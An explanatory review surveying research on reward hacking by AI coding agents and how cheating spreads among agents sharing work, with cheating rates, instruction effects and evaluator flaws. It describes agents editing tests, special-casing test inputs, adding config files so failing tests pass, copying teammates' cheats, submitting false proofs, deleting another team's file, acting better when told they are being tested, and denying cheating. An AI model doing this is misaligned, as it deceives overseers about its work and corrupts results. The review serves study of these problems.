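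The researchers told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, so any program that passed had broken the rules. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the original human fix against the altered tests and discarded any task where the fix still passed. The agents had access to the tests and could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, and four other leading models from 2025 cheated on 39 to 70 per cent. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the equivalent contest questions. Those questions involve a single file, and the agent could only submit code, whereas the SWE-bench tasks came with a whole project and a full set of tools. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

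The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a test or interfered with how the evaluator compared results. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other methods. Hiding the tests cut the cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

An agent can't score on an impossible task without cheating, so these rates are probably higher than the same models would show on ordinary work. They may still be a fair estimate of cheating late in an evolutionary search, when agents have run out of honest improvements but are still told to raise the score.

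Anthropic has tested later models on impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of them and the older Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 per cent, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's test report on Mythos Preview.

### A user who keeps asking for a higher score

In most contests an agent can make progress without cheating, and the temptation to cheat comes from demands for a higher score. Chen, Lau and colleagues built AgentPressureBench to study this in *Chasing the Public Score* (2026). Its 34 tasks are adapted from machine-learning contests, mostly from Kaggle. In each task, an agent improves a program that learns from examples and then makes predictions on a public test set. The agent's workspace contains the correct answers to that set, while a private test set stays hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reports the public score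 and asks for a better one, with messages such as "This still is not enough!!!"

Thirteen agents attempted each of 34 tasks three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut, mainly by copying them into its output or training on them. They found 403 such runs (30 per cent). The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but its rates for each model family fit 403. Exploits appeared in every task and came from every agent except Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. GPT-5.4 exploited the answers in 97 per cent of its runs. GPT models overall did so in 61 per cent, and Claude models in 27 per cent.

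The total of 403 came from a language model, which missed 15 exploits and wrongly reported two when checked against human verdicts on 214 rounds. The true total is therefore probably higher.

Agents that did better on the private test set also tended to exploit more. The rank correlation between the two was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30 (1 would mean identical rankings). This correlation is strong, but it is based on 13 agents. Four were older models from Meta and DeepSeek that rarely exploited anything, so part of the correlation reflects a difference between generations of models.

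How often agents cheated also depended on the user's tone. In a smaller experiment with three tasks and four agents, a quarter of runs contained an exploit by the fifth round when the user was polite, and three quarters did when the user was demanding. The figure was 42 per cent when the user was abusive, but those runs had the worst results on the private test set.

### Searching for the known fix

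The bugs in SWE-bench already have fixes, which an agent may be able to find. Jain's 2026 audit for Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, looked for this on SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark. The audit, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used a language model to read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63 per cent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's stored history.

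Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Cursor has an interest in how its rivals' scores look, but the largest drop in the study was for its own model, Composer 2.5, which fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

The two Opus figures suggest that the agent seldom needed to cheat. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but the restrictions lowered that score by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks where it retrieved a fix by itself. Some of the lookups may also have been acceptable. An engineer who found an existing fix for a bug would normally use it, and Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow this. The score is misleading only if the owner reads it as a measure of problem-solving.

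The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same restrictions, so the behaviour had grown quickly within one model family. GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Jain also warns that cheating attempts became more frequent when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping, as is common in long automated searches.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents would still look for an existing answer when none was available. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and none belonged to a public benchmark. Gui removed every later version of the code from each project's history and blocked network access. Nine models attempted each task three times.

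Eight of the nine served as the main test group, and nearly all of them searched for a later fix. They typically made an honest attempt first. When that stalled, they searched the project's history, then the lower-level storage beneath it, and finally the rest of the machine. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, that such benchmarks often start from a copy of the project made before the fix, and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. It found nothing and went back to the task.

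The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, which Gui identified by how much a model's results varied from one try to the next. Every task drew attempts except correcting a malformed email address and adding a missing label for an image format. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed essentially no cheating. Its one recorded search was on a task about build settings, where looking at installed software is part of the work.

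These results show that cheating attempts are widespread, but they don't establish a general rate. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating and couldn't test any GPT models. The agents could read the code but not change it, so they couldn't test ideas the way an engineer usually would, which may have made searching more attractive.

### What the instructions change

Chen and colleagues repeated three of their tasks with four agents under different instructions. With the default wording, all 12 runs exploited the public answers. A reminder to treat the answers as part of a held-out test set reduced the number to nine. In one of those nine runs, Claude Opus 4.6 decided that it shouldn't train on the answers but then copied them straight into its output. When the instructions explicitly banned using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, one of the 12 runs still exploited them.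 That is a large effect, but with so few runs the true rate under the ban could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent.

Other tests give less consistent results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Under the mildest instructions, 37 per cent of passes involved cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces 2025 results from METR in which a plain request not to cheat had no effect.

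| Test | Models | Cheating with the weaker instruction | Cheating with the stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest questions (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| SWE-bench tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Public answers (Chen and colleagues) | Four agents | 100% | 8% |
| Hacking exercises (Kouremetis) | 22 models | 33% | 8.5% |
| Impossible problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
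| METR's 2025 test (MIRI) | One model | 80% | 80% |

The strongest instruction on the contest questions was to stop and report any flawed test, which gave the model an honest way to finish. Chen and colleagues named the exact shortcut in their ban. METR's request was just "Please do not cheat", and when METR instead asked the model to use only the methods the task's designer intended, it cheated at a rate of 95 per cent. Instructions may work best when they specify what counts as cheating. But even a precise rule had little effect on the SWE-bench tasks, and the warnings increased cheating in four of Kouremetis's models.

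### Lower rates in the newest models

In the TechRadar news article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (6 December 2026), Cawley reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often an agent cheats while doing ordinary tasks.

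*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of agents in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

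| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is good evidence of improvement, since the test was the same. The order of the leading models is less certain, as the error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

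The same models cheated much more often in a different test, a benchmark still in development. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent. The rate for Opus 5.5 is seven times its rate in Gray Swan's test.

The post also gives a reason to doubt low cheating rates in general. A model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested may look more honest in a safety test than it is at work. In one task with an obvious planted temptation, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a sentence telling it that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

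Such a model may still behave badly in a program contest, even though a contest is also a kind of test. peralice tried this with a public programming task that asks for a faster program and has a known weakness in its scoring. Fable 5.2 did much of the work outside the part of the program that the evaluator measured, and tailored its code to the evaluation cases. peralice calls these findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

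Agents' own accounts are a poor check on cheating. In some of the runs that peralice examined, Fable 5.2 described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code, which at first made the grader's verdict of cheating look mistaken. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent for one of them, GPT-5.4.

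### A low rate among thousands of candidates

A cheating rate of 0.8 per cent may be acceptable to a person who uses one agent for one job, but it is too high for a large contest. If each candidate independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit would be 55 per cent among 100 candidates and 99.97 per cent among 1,000. At a rate of 4.1 per cent, an exploit would be almost certain among 100 candidates. To keep the chance below 5 per cent with 1,000 candidates, the rate would have to be no more than about one in 20,000. A tester would need nearly 60,000 runs without a single cheat to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was that low.

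These figures assume that the evaluator has a flaw to exploit and that every candidate is equally likely to exploit it, but either assumption could be wrong. Gray Swan's rate is an average over 25 scenarios. An average of 4 per cent could come from a model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24.

With the first model, a contest of 100 candidates has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one exploit, but contains only about four on average. With the second, a contest on a randomly chosen task has a 4 per cent chance of containing any exploits, but if it does, all 100 candidates are exploits. An owner who reads ten of the programs would probably miss the exploits in the first case but would almost certainly notice them in the second.

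Actual cheating seems closer to the second pattern. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating on peralice's benchmark came from two environments, and GPT-5's rate in *ImpossibleBench* varied greatly with the type of task. A model's average rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cheat in a particular contest. Running a few dozen agents on the actual task and reading what they produce would be more informative, though this can still miss an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 candidates.

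### A learned habit or a faulty task

Gui explains cheating as a *learned shortcut*. Coding models learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in its rewarded attempts more likely. The reward usually comes from automatic tests, so training selects a model's habits by benchmark score, much as an evolutionary agent team selects programs. If some training tasks leak their answers, the model learns to look for leaks.

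*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early training run, the model cheated by recovering existing solutions in 12 per cent of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, and in 43 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. Without these changes, much of the behaviour that the training reinforced would have been cheating.

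*Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports the same view, reporting cheating rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model trained mainly with reinforcement learning. A related model trained differently cheated much less on the same tasks.

Other researchers focus on the tasks themselves. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark builders must make their benchmarks secure by design, because capable models will find the flaws without encouragement. The US standards agency NIST likewise notes that agents can cheat on SWE-bench Verified by accessing newer versions of the software. Its 2025 audit of 40 hacking tasks found only four cases where an agent solved a task by finding a solution online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On this view, the AgentPressureBench results are unsurprising, since the answers were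 in the workspace and the user asked only for a higher score.

Both Gui and Jain tested Claude Opus 4.8. Gui concluded from its clean record that Anthropic had resolved the problem in its recent models. That is hard to reconcile with Jain's audit, where the same model retrieved most of its successful fixes. The comparison isn't exact because the tasks, tools and effort settings differed, but Opus 4.8 may use answers that are easy to find without searching for hidden ones. This would favour the faulty-task explanation for Opus. That explanation can't account for the models that searched Gui's sealed environment, where there was nothing to find. Their behaviour looks like a habit, although Gui studied only finished models and couldn't trace it to their training.

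Repairing the training tasks may not stop models from cheating either. A LessWrong discussion, *anthropic has some alignment problems*, points out that a model that never cheats in well-guarded tasks may have learned not to cheat at all, or only not to cheat where it would gain nothing. It would behave the same way in either case until it met a flaw that its developers had missed.

Under either explanation, the owner of a contest can remove a known exploit by closing the flaw behind it. The agents' habits matter for flaws that nobody has found yet, where many agents may cheat from the start. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work they could copy.

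## How exploits spread among agents that share their work

An exploit can spread among agents by inheritance or by copying. In inheritance, the selection rule picks the exploit as a parent, and the next model has to write a variation of it. That is how the 69 highest-scoring programs in one scheduling search all came to leave out transactions. In copying, an agent that is free to write anything reads a teammate's exploit and chooses to use it too. For example, an agent in the compressor contest might have a decent program of its own, open the folder of past attempts, see that an empty file is ranked first, and abandon its program to copy it.

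Agents can copy an exploit if they can see one another's results, as they can in CORAL and the other systems with shared folders. Copying doesn't require parents, an archive or a ranking, so researchers can study it without running an evolutionary search, and so far they have mostly done so.

### What agents do after seeing a cheat

The largest such study is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, fixing the design and predictions of each before running it. The experiments included 20,111 agents, where an "agent" is one model session in one round. They used six commercial models, but 16,129 of the agents ran on one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

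The problems came from *ImpossibleBench*, and each had one faulty visible test that no correct program could pass. All the agents had instructions not to change the tests or write special cases for the test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task could write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by tailoring its code to that test.

In one experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. After each round, a shared file listed every teammate's code and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated 94 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for agents that saw only honest work and 7 per cent for agents working alone.

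These were live teams, so the cheats were real, but nobody could assign agents to the two groups at random. Teammates work on the same problem, and some problems are probably more tempting to cheat on than others. A tempting problem would produce cheats in both rounds even if nobody copied anything, so the gap between 4 and 94 per cent probably overstates the effect of copying.

Most of the other experiments avoid this difficulty because Vaid planted the first cheat, often using code that an agent had written in the live teams. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent. The share rose from 9 to 86 per cent for the older gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. A single example therefore has a large effect, although gpt-5.6-luna often cheated without one.

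### Permission and a working example

The 44 per cent is surprising because the same model cheated only 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid found that one sentence in the team instructions explained the difference. It told agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, though cheating was still banned. The table shows how often gpt-5.6-luna cheated with and without this "acceptance sentence". The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

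| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, without the acceptance sentence | 6% |
| The acceptance sentence but no teammates' work | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no acceptance sentence | 64% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, without the acceptance sentence | 81% |
| A cheat and the acceptance sentence, but no labels | 88% |
| A cheat labelled accepted, with the acceptance sentence | 96% |
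| An accepted cheat, followed by a line reversing the acceptance after an audit | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Vaid gives two possible explanations. The label may act as permission, and agents shown an accepted cheat often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Or the cheat may supply a method, since no honest program can pass these problems and a teammate's cheat is the only working code an agent has seen. Vaid stresses permission because of the label experiments, but the figures support the second explanation at least as strongly. An example with no sign of approval raised cheating from 6 to 64 per cent, while the acceptance sentence without an example raised it to 44 per cent.

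How the example is written also matters. In a direct comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one the experimenters had written. A study that plants an artificial-looking exploit may therefore underestimate how fast an agent-written one would spread.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. The AI reviewer in the last row approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Some of the 59 might have cheated anyway, because that experiment had no group that saw no cheat. The effect of the audit line is easier to interpret, because the same experiment included an accepted cheat without that line. Adding the line cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, so most agents still copied the code after learning that an audit had rejected it.

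Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem moved on to another with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to depend on the conversation, and restarting an agent would remove much of it.

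### One cheater among 256 agents

To see how far a single cheat can spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 other planted agents always submitted correct code. The remaining 191 were real agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours. The networks did not mark any submission as accepted.

On the first problem, 11 per cent of the agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 per cent did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for the rest. But the planted cheater can't have started all of this, because only six agents in each network could see its code and about 21 of the 191 cheated in that first round. Failure seems to have led some of the others to cheat. In a separate experiment, cheating rose from zero to 14 per cent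 when agents had six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test.

None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so the rate of spread comes from only one problem. The networks still show that a cheat can spread among hundreds of agents without any label of approval.

Warnings helped if they came early. In networks where honest agents posted messages saying the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without the messages. In smaller teams where agents could see an unlabelled cheat, one warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, however, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. A warning also had little effect when an honest agent put it above its own code in the record instead of in the chat. In that case 78 of 84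 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the warning.

### A false proof in the shared library

Vaid chose problems that no agent could pass honestly. By contrast, a case study by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in September 2026, describes an exploit that started and spread during genuine work. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. They gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The instructions banned any attempt to get around the checking, on penalty of a score of zero.

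In the first hour, the agents proved 37 of the conjectures. Then one agent, stuck on a problem, found a flaw in the grader that let a submission pass without proving the original statement. Within 27 minutes, the agents had submitted false proofs that passed the grader for all 34 remaining problems.

Two features of the set-up helped the exploit spread. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for useful techniques found the false proofs, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. It also locked each problem to the first agent to submit an accepted answer, so a valid proof that came later could never replace a false one, and every accepted false proof left fewer problems for the honest agents.

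According to the researchers, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 472*, some agents gave up and used the exploit after cheating agents had repeatedly beaten them to problems they were trying to prove honestly. These agents could also see in the library that nobody had lost credit for cheating, and some concluded that the threat of a zero score was a bluff.

Of all the agents, 9 per cent used the exploit without hesitation, 5 per cent used it after first holding back, 24 per cent objected, and 62 per cent never noticed it. Agents that never noticed the exploit couldn't copy it, so the rate of copying is better measured among the 38 that knew about it. Of those, 14 used it, or 37 per cent. That is far below the 94 per cent in Vaid's live teams, but 14 agents were enough to take every remaining problem.

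The objectors audited the library, warned other agents, staged boycotts and reported the flaw, but none of this stopped the exploit. Clark explains that nobody was reading the agents' reports during the run, and that the agents had no way to challenge a proof or remove it from the library. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. We can't tell from a case study like this how much the library and the lock each contributed, though the lock gave honest agents a reason to cheat that Vaid's agents never had.

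### Which models copy

Vaid's results differ sharply by developer. All five OpenAI models and two small open models copied accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An earlier study ranks the two companies in the opposite order. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained small open models on programming contests with a weak evaluator, to produce some that cheated reliably. One model learned to add a configuration file that makes failed tests show up as passes. Another learned to end the test program early and signal success. The researchers then gave other models 3, 5 or 10 of the cheating models' accepted programs as examples. The examples came from other problems, so a model could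 copy the trick but not the answer. A program counted as a copy only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak evaluator and failed a strict one.

The table gives the results for the configuration-file trick. The last column covers only the problems on which a model's first attempt failed. The model then saw the error report and could try again.

| Model | Copied at first attempt, 3 examples | Copied at first attempt, 10 examples | Copied after a failure, 10 examples |
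|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |

The two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest. They tested different model versions. Copying at the first attempt fell from 85 per cent with Opus 4.7 to 17 per cent with Opus 5, so a further fall with Opus 5.5 would not be surprising. GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied at first but often did after a failure, and Vaid's agents could run the faulty test and see it fail before they submitted. Vaid also gave every agent an honest alternative, which Opus 5.5 chose each time.

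How ordinary an exploit looks also affects how often agents copy it. Opus 4.7 copied the configuration file up to 85 per cent of the time, but the early exit at most 19 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because the file looks like part of a normal test setup, while a bare exit command has no obvious connection with the task. They also warn that a low rate doesn't always indicate honesty, because a weak model may be unable to make the exploit work.

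In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026), a software engineer, looked for copying in a more everyday setting and found none. Mawer wrote a small library that adds sales tax to prices, with three tests that no single tax rate or rounding rule could satisfy. In some versions, the code already contained a special case for another awkward test, with a comment saying that a colleague had approved it. Mawer then ran Anthropic's Claude Code 200 times with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, asking it to fix the failing test, and none of the runs added a special case.

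This is one engineer's test of one product. Only 80 of the 200 runs had the old special case in their code, and finding no copies in 80 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4 per cent. Mawer argues that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts, so the remedy is to fix the acceptance rules. But the choice of model explains the result at least as well, because both models belong to the same generation as Opus 5.5, which didn't copy in Vaid's experiments even when the cheat was labelled as accepted.

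### When copying takes off and when it dies out

An exploit that some agents copy doesn't necessarily take over, because honest solutions compete with it for attention. Hu and colleagues worked out the condition. Suppose that each agent reads k accepted programs before writing its own. Let θ be the chance that it submits the exploit when exactly one of the k programs uses it, and u the chance that it solves the problem honestly when none does. While exploits are rare, each round multiplies their share of the accepted programs by

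```
R = kθ / u
```

The exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. For example, suppose each agent reads five programs and θ is 10 per cent. If agents solve a problem honestly 80 per cent of the time, R is 0.63 and the exploit's share shrinks by more than a third each round. If they solve it honestly 25 per cent of the time, R is 2 and the share doubles. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but the harder problem produces fewer honest programs to dilute the exploit.

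The formula helps explain why copying was so strong in Vaid's teams, where u was zero and every accepted program an agent could read was a cheat. When the exploit appeared, the DeepMind agents had already proved the 37 conjectures they could prove fastest, so honest proofs of the rest would have been slow to arrive. An evolutionary search is in a similar position late in a run, when honest improvements are rare.

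Hu and colleagues also ran chains, in which each agent read accepted programs from the agent before it and only the first agent saw the original cheater's work. Honest solutions diluted the exploit over the full set of problems, but it often survived on problems that a model solved no more than half the time. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-exit trick became more common along the chain because the agents added increasingly persuasive comments to justify it.

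After six steps, other models were also more likely to copy the trick. GPT-5.5 had copied the original version on 4 to 5 per cent of the problems it first failed, and it copied the version with Gemini's justifications on 25 to 30 per cent. No evaluator had scored the comments. Models copied programs with better justifications more often, so copying alone can refine an exploit.

Exploits can also spread when agents share plans instead of code. Hu and colleagues had a cheating model write plans in plain language for other models to carry out. Every model they tried as a coder produced exploits, in the worst case on 41 per cent of problems. With an honest planner, the rate was 1 per cent or less.

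### Faults that no agent owns

An agent can also let a fault pass without copying it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers designed the task so that no program could do both, which forced the agents to choose between safety and lower costs.

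Teams made less safe choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and small with two weaker models. Stronger models didn't always have larger gaps, though. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

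The researchers blame *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Programmers assigned to one module often never ran the whole system. Those that did and saw it miss sick patients were less likely to fix the fault than an agent working alone. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they helped explain the gap for only one model.

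Neither reviewing each other's work nor a group chat reliably helped the agents close the gap. The best remedy was to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one agent responsible for meeting it, with authority to change anyone's code. The study covers only Claude models and doesn't involve exploits, but a team where each agent handles one part of the compressor could similarly miss a fault such as an evaluator that never restores the compressed files.

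### Honest agents can still pass an exploit on

In Mawer's test, none of the 80 runs with the old special case in their code removed it. Nobody had asked them to, and an engineer might well leave approved code alone. An evolutionary loop would count those 80 programs as descendants that carry the exploit, although no agent copied anything.

A model that refuses to copy an exploit, as Opus 5.5 did, protects a team whose members write their own programs. But in an evolutionary search, the selection rule can give the same model a parent program that already contains the exploit. The child program inherits the exploit unless the model removes it, and if the model does, the child scores lower than its parent and the loop is likely to discard it.

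Exploits can also spread by copying, despite the barriers that slow inheritance. Islands stop a program from becoming a parent everywhere at once, but in the system built by Peng and colleagues, an agent can read the code of programs on neighbouring islands. Deleting an exploit from the archive also doesn't remove it from the agents' notes, and the DeepMind agents had written the exploit into theirs.

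Nobody has measured how much each route contributes to a single search. Vaid's networks had no selection. In the searches that Oved and colleagues audited, agents did not share folders, but the prompts could include high-scoring programs besides the parent, so a model may have copied an exploit it hadn't inherited. An experiment could separate the two routes by choosing parents at random in some runs and showing models only the parent program in others.

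Selection can also act on the agents themselves. Hu and colleagues asked models to assign each task to one of four coders based on the coders' past work and pass records. Several models chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same coder. A cheating coder that gets more tasks also produces more code for other agents to read. In another test, a model read all four coders' submissions and pass results, then wrote a final program. Some final programs contained the exploit when only the cheater had passed, but almost none did when an honest coder had also passed.

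## Reports from engineering and research projects

Experiments and audits can show how a search goes wrong, but they rarely cover how the winning program performs in use. Companies and research groups that run these searches for their own purposes sometimes report on this. Their reports differ widely in how much an outsider can check.

### Results that anyone can check

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels reduces the 4×4 case to 49. Novikov and colleagues describe Strassen's method as the best previously known in this setting. AlphaEvolve reached 48 by evolving an optimisation program through 15 mutations, and that program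 then searched for the formulas.

Anyone can verify the formulas by multiplying them out and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. They hold for every pair of matrices, so there are no particular test cases to overfit. But the achievement is narrow, because the formulas save only one multiplication in 49, or 2 per cent. The count also leaves out additions and the time spent moving data, so a program that uses the formulas may not run any faster.

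Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Their report, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, includes the failures and the problems they attempted only briefly. In most cases AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer, and in several it found a better one. For example, in a few days and with some advice about symmetry, it placed 112 points on a 64×64 grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle. The previous best was 110, and earlier researchers had suspected that 112 was possible but failed to find such an arrangement in months of trying.

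Later work found the exact answers to one problem, so we can see how good AlphaEvolve's improvements were. The task was to write N! (the product of all whole numbers up to N) as a product of N factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. AlphaEvolve beat an existing program for 20 values of N between 140 and 510. For N = 200, it raised the smallest factor from 56 to 59, and an exact method then showed that 59 was the best possible. All 20 improvements were genuine. Ten were optimal, and the other ten fell short by at most three.

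Mathematicians have since beaten some of AlphaEvolve's records. In a problem about sums and differences of sets, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.145 to 1.158, and mathematicians then raised it to 1.173 with methods closer to the older ones. AlphaEvolve's bound is still correct, because a construction remains valid after someone finds a better one. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

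AlphaEvolve's failures on such problems are just as easy to see, so they waste computing time but don't mislead anyone. In a problem about sequences of +1 and −1, its progress slowed at about 200 terms, and a hint raised that to 380. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms.

The mathematicians usually set up a problem within a few hours, while the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed many months. One likely reason is that a published mathematical problem already defines what counts as a solution.

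### Approximate checks and impossible scores

Even in mathematics, many evaluators only approximate the quantity that matters. The four mathematicians first tried to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Their evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the sampling to get an impossibly high score. The mathematicians say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size. This approach improved the known bounds on several related problems.

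Another exploit came from a geometric mistake in the evaluator. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph of triangles against links. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. But parts of the true curve bulge upward, so a straight line between two valid points can pass through combinations that no network has. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

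The mathematicians noticed the problem because the score was better than the known optimum. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that are guaranteed to hold, and the search then converged on the correct curve. On an open problem, where nobody knows the optimum, a score that was slightly too good could have been mistaken for a discovery.

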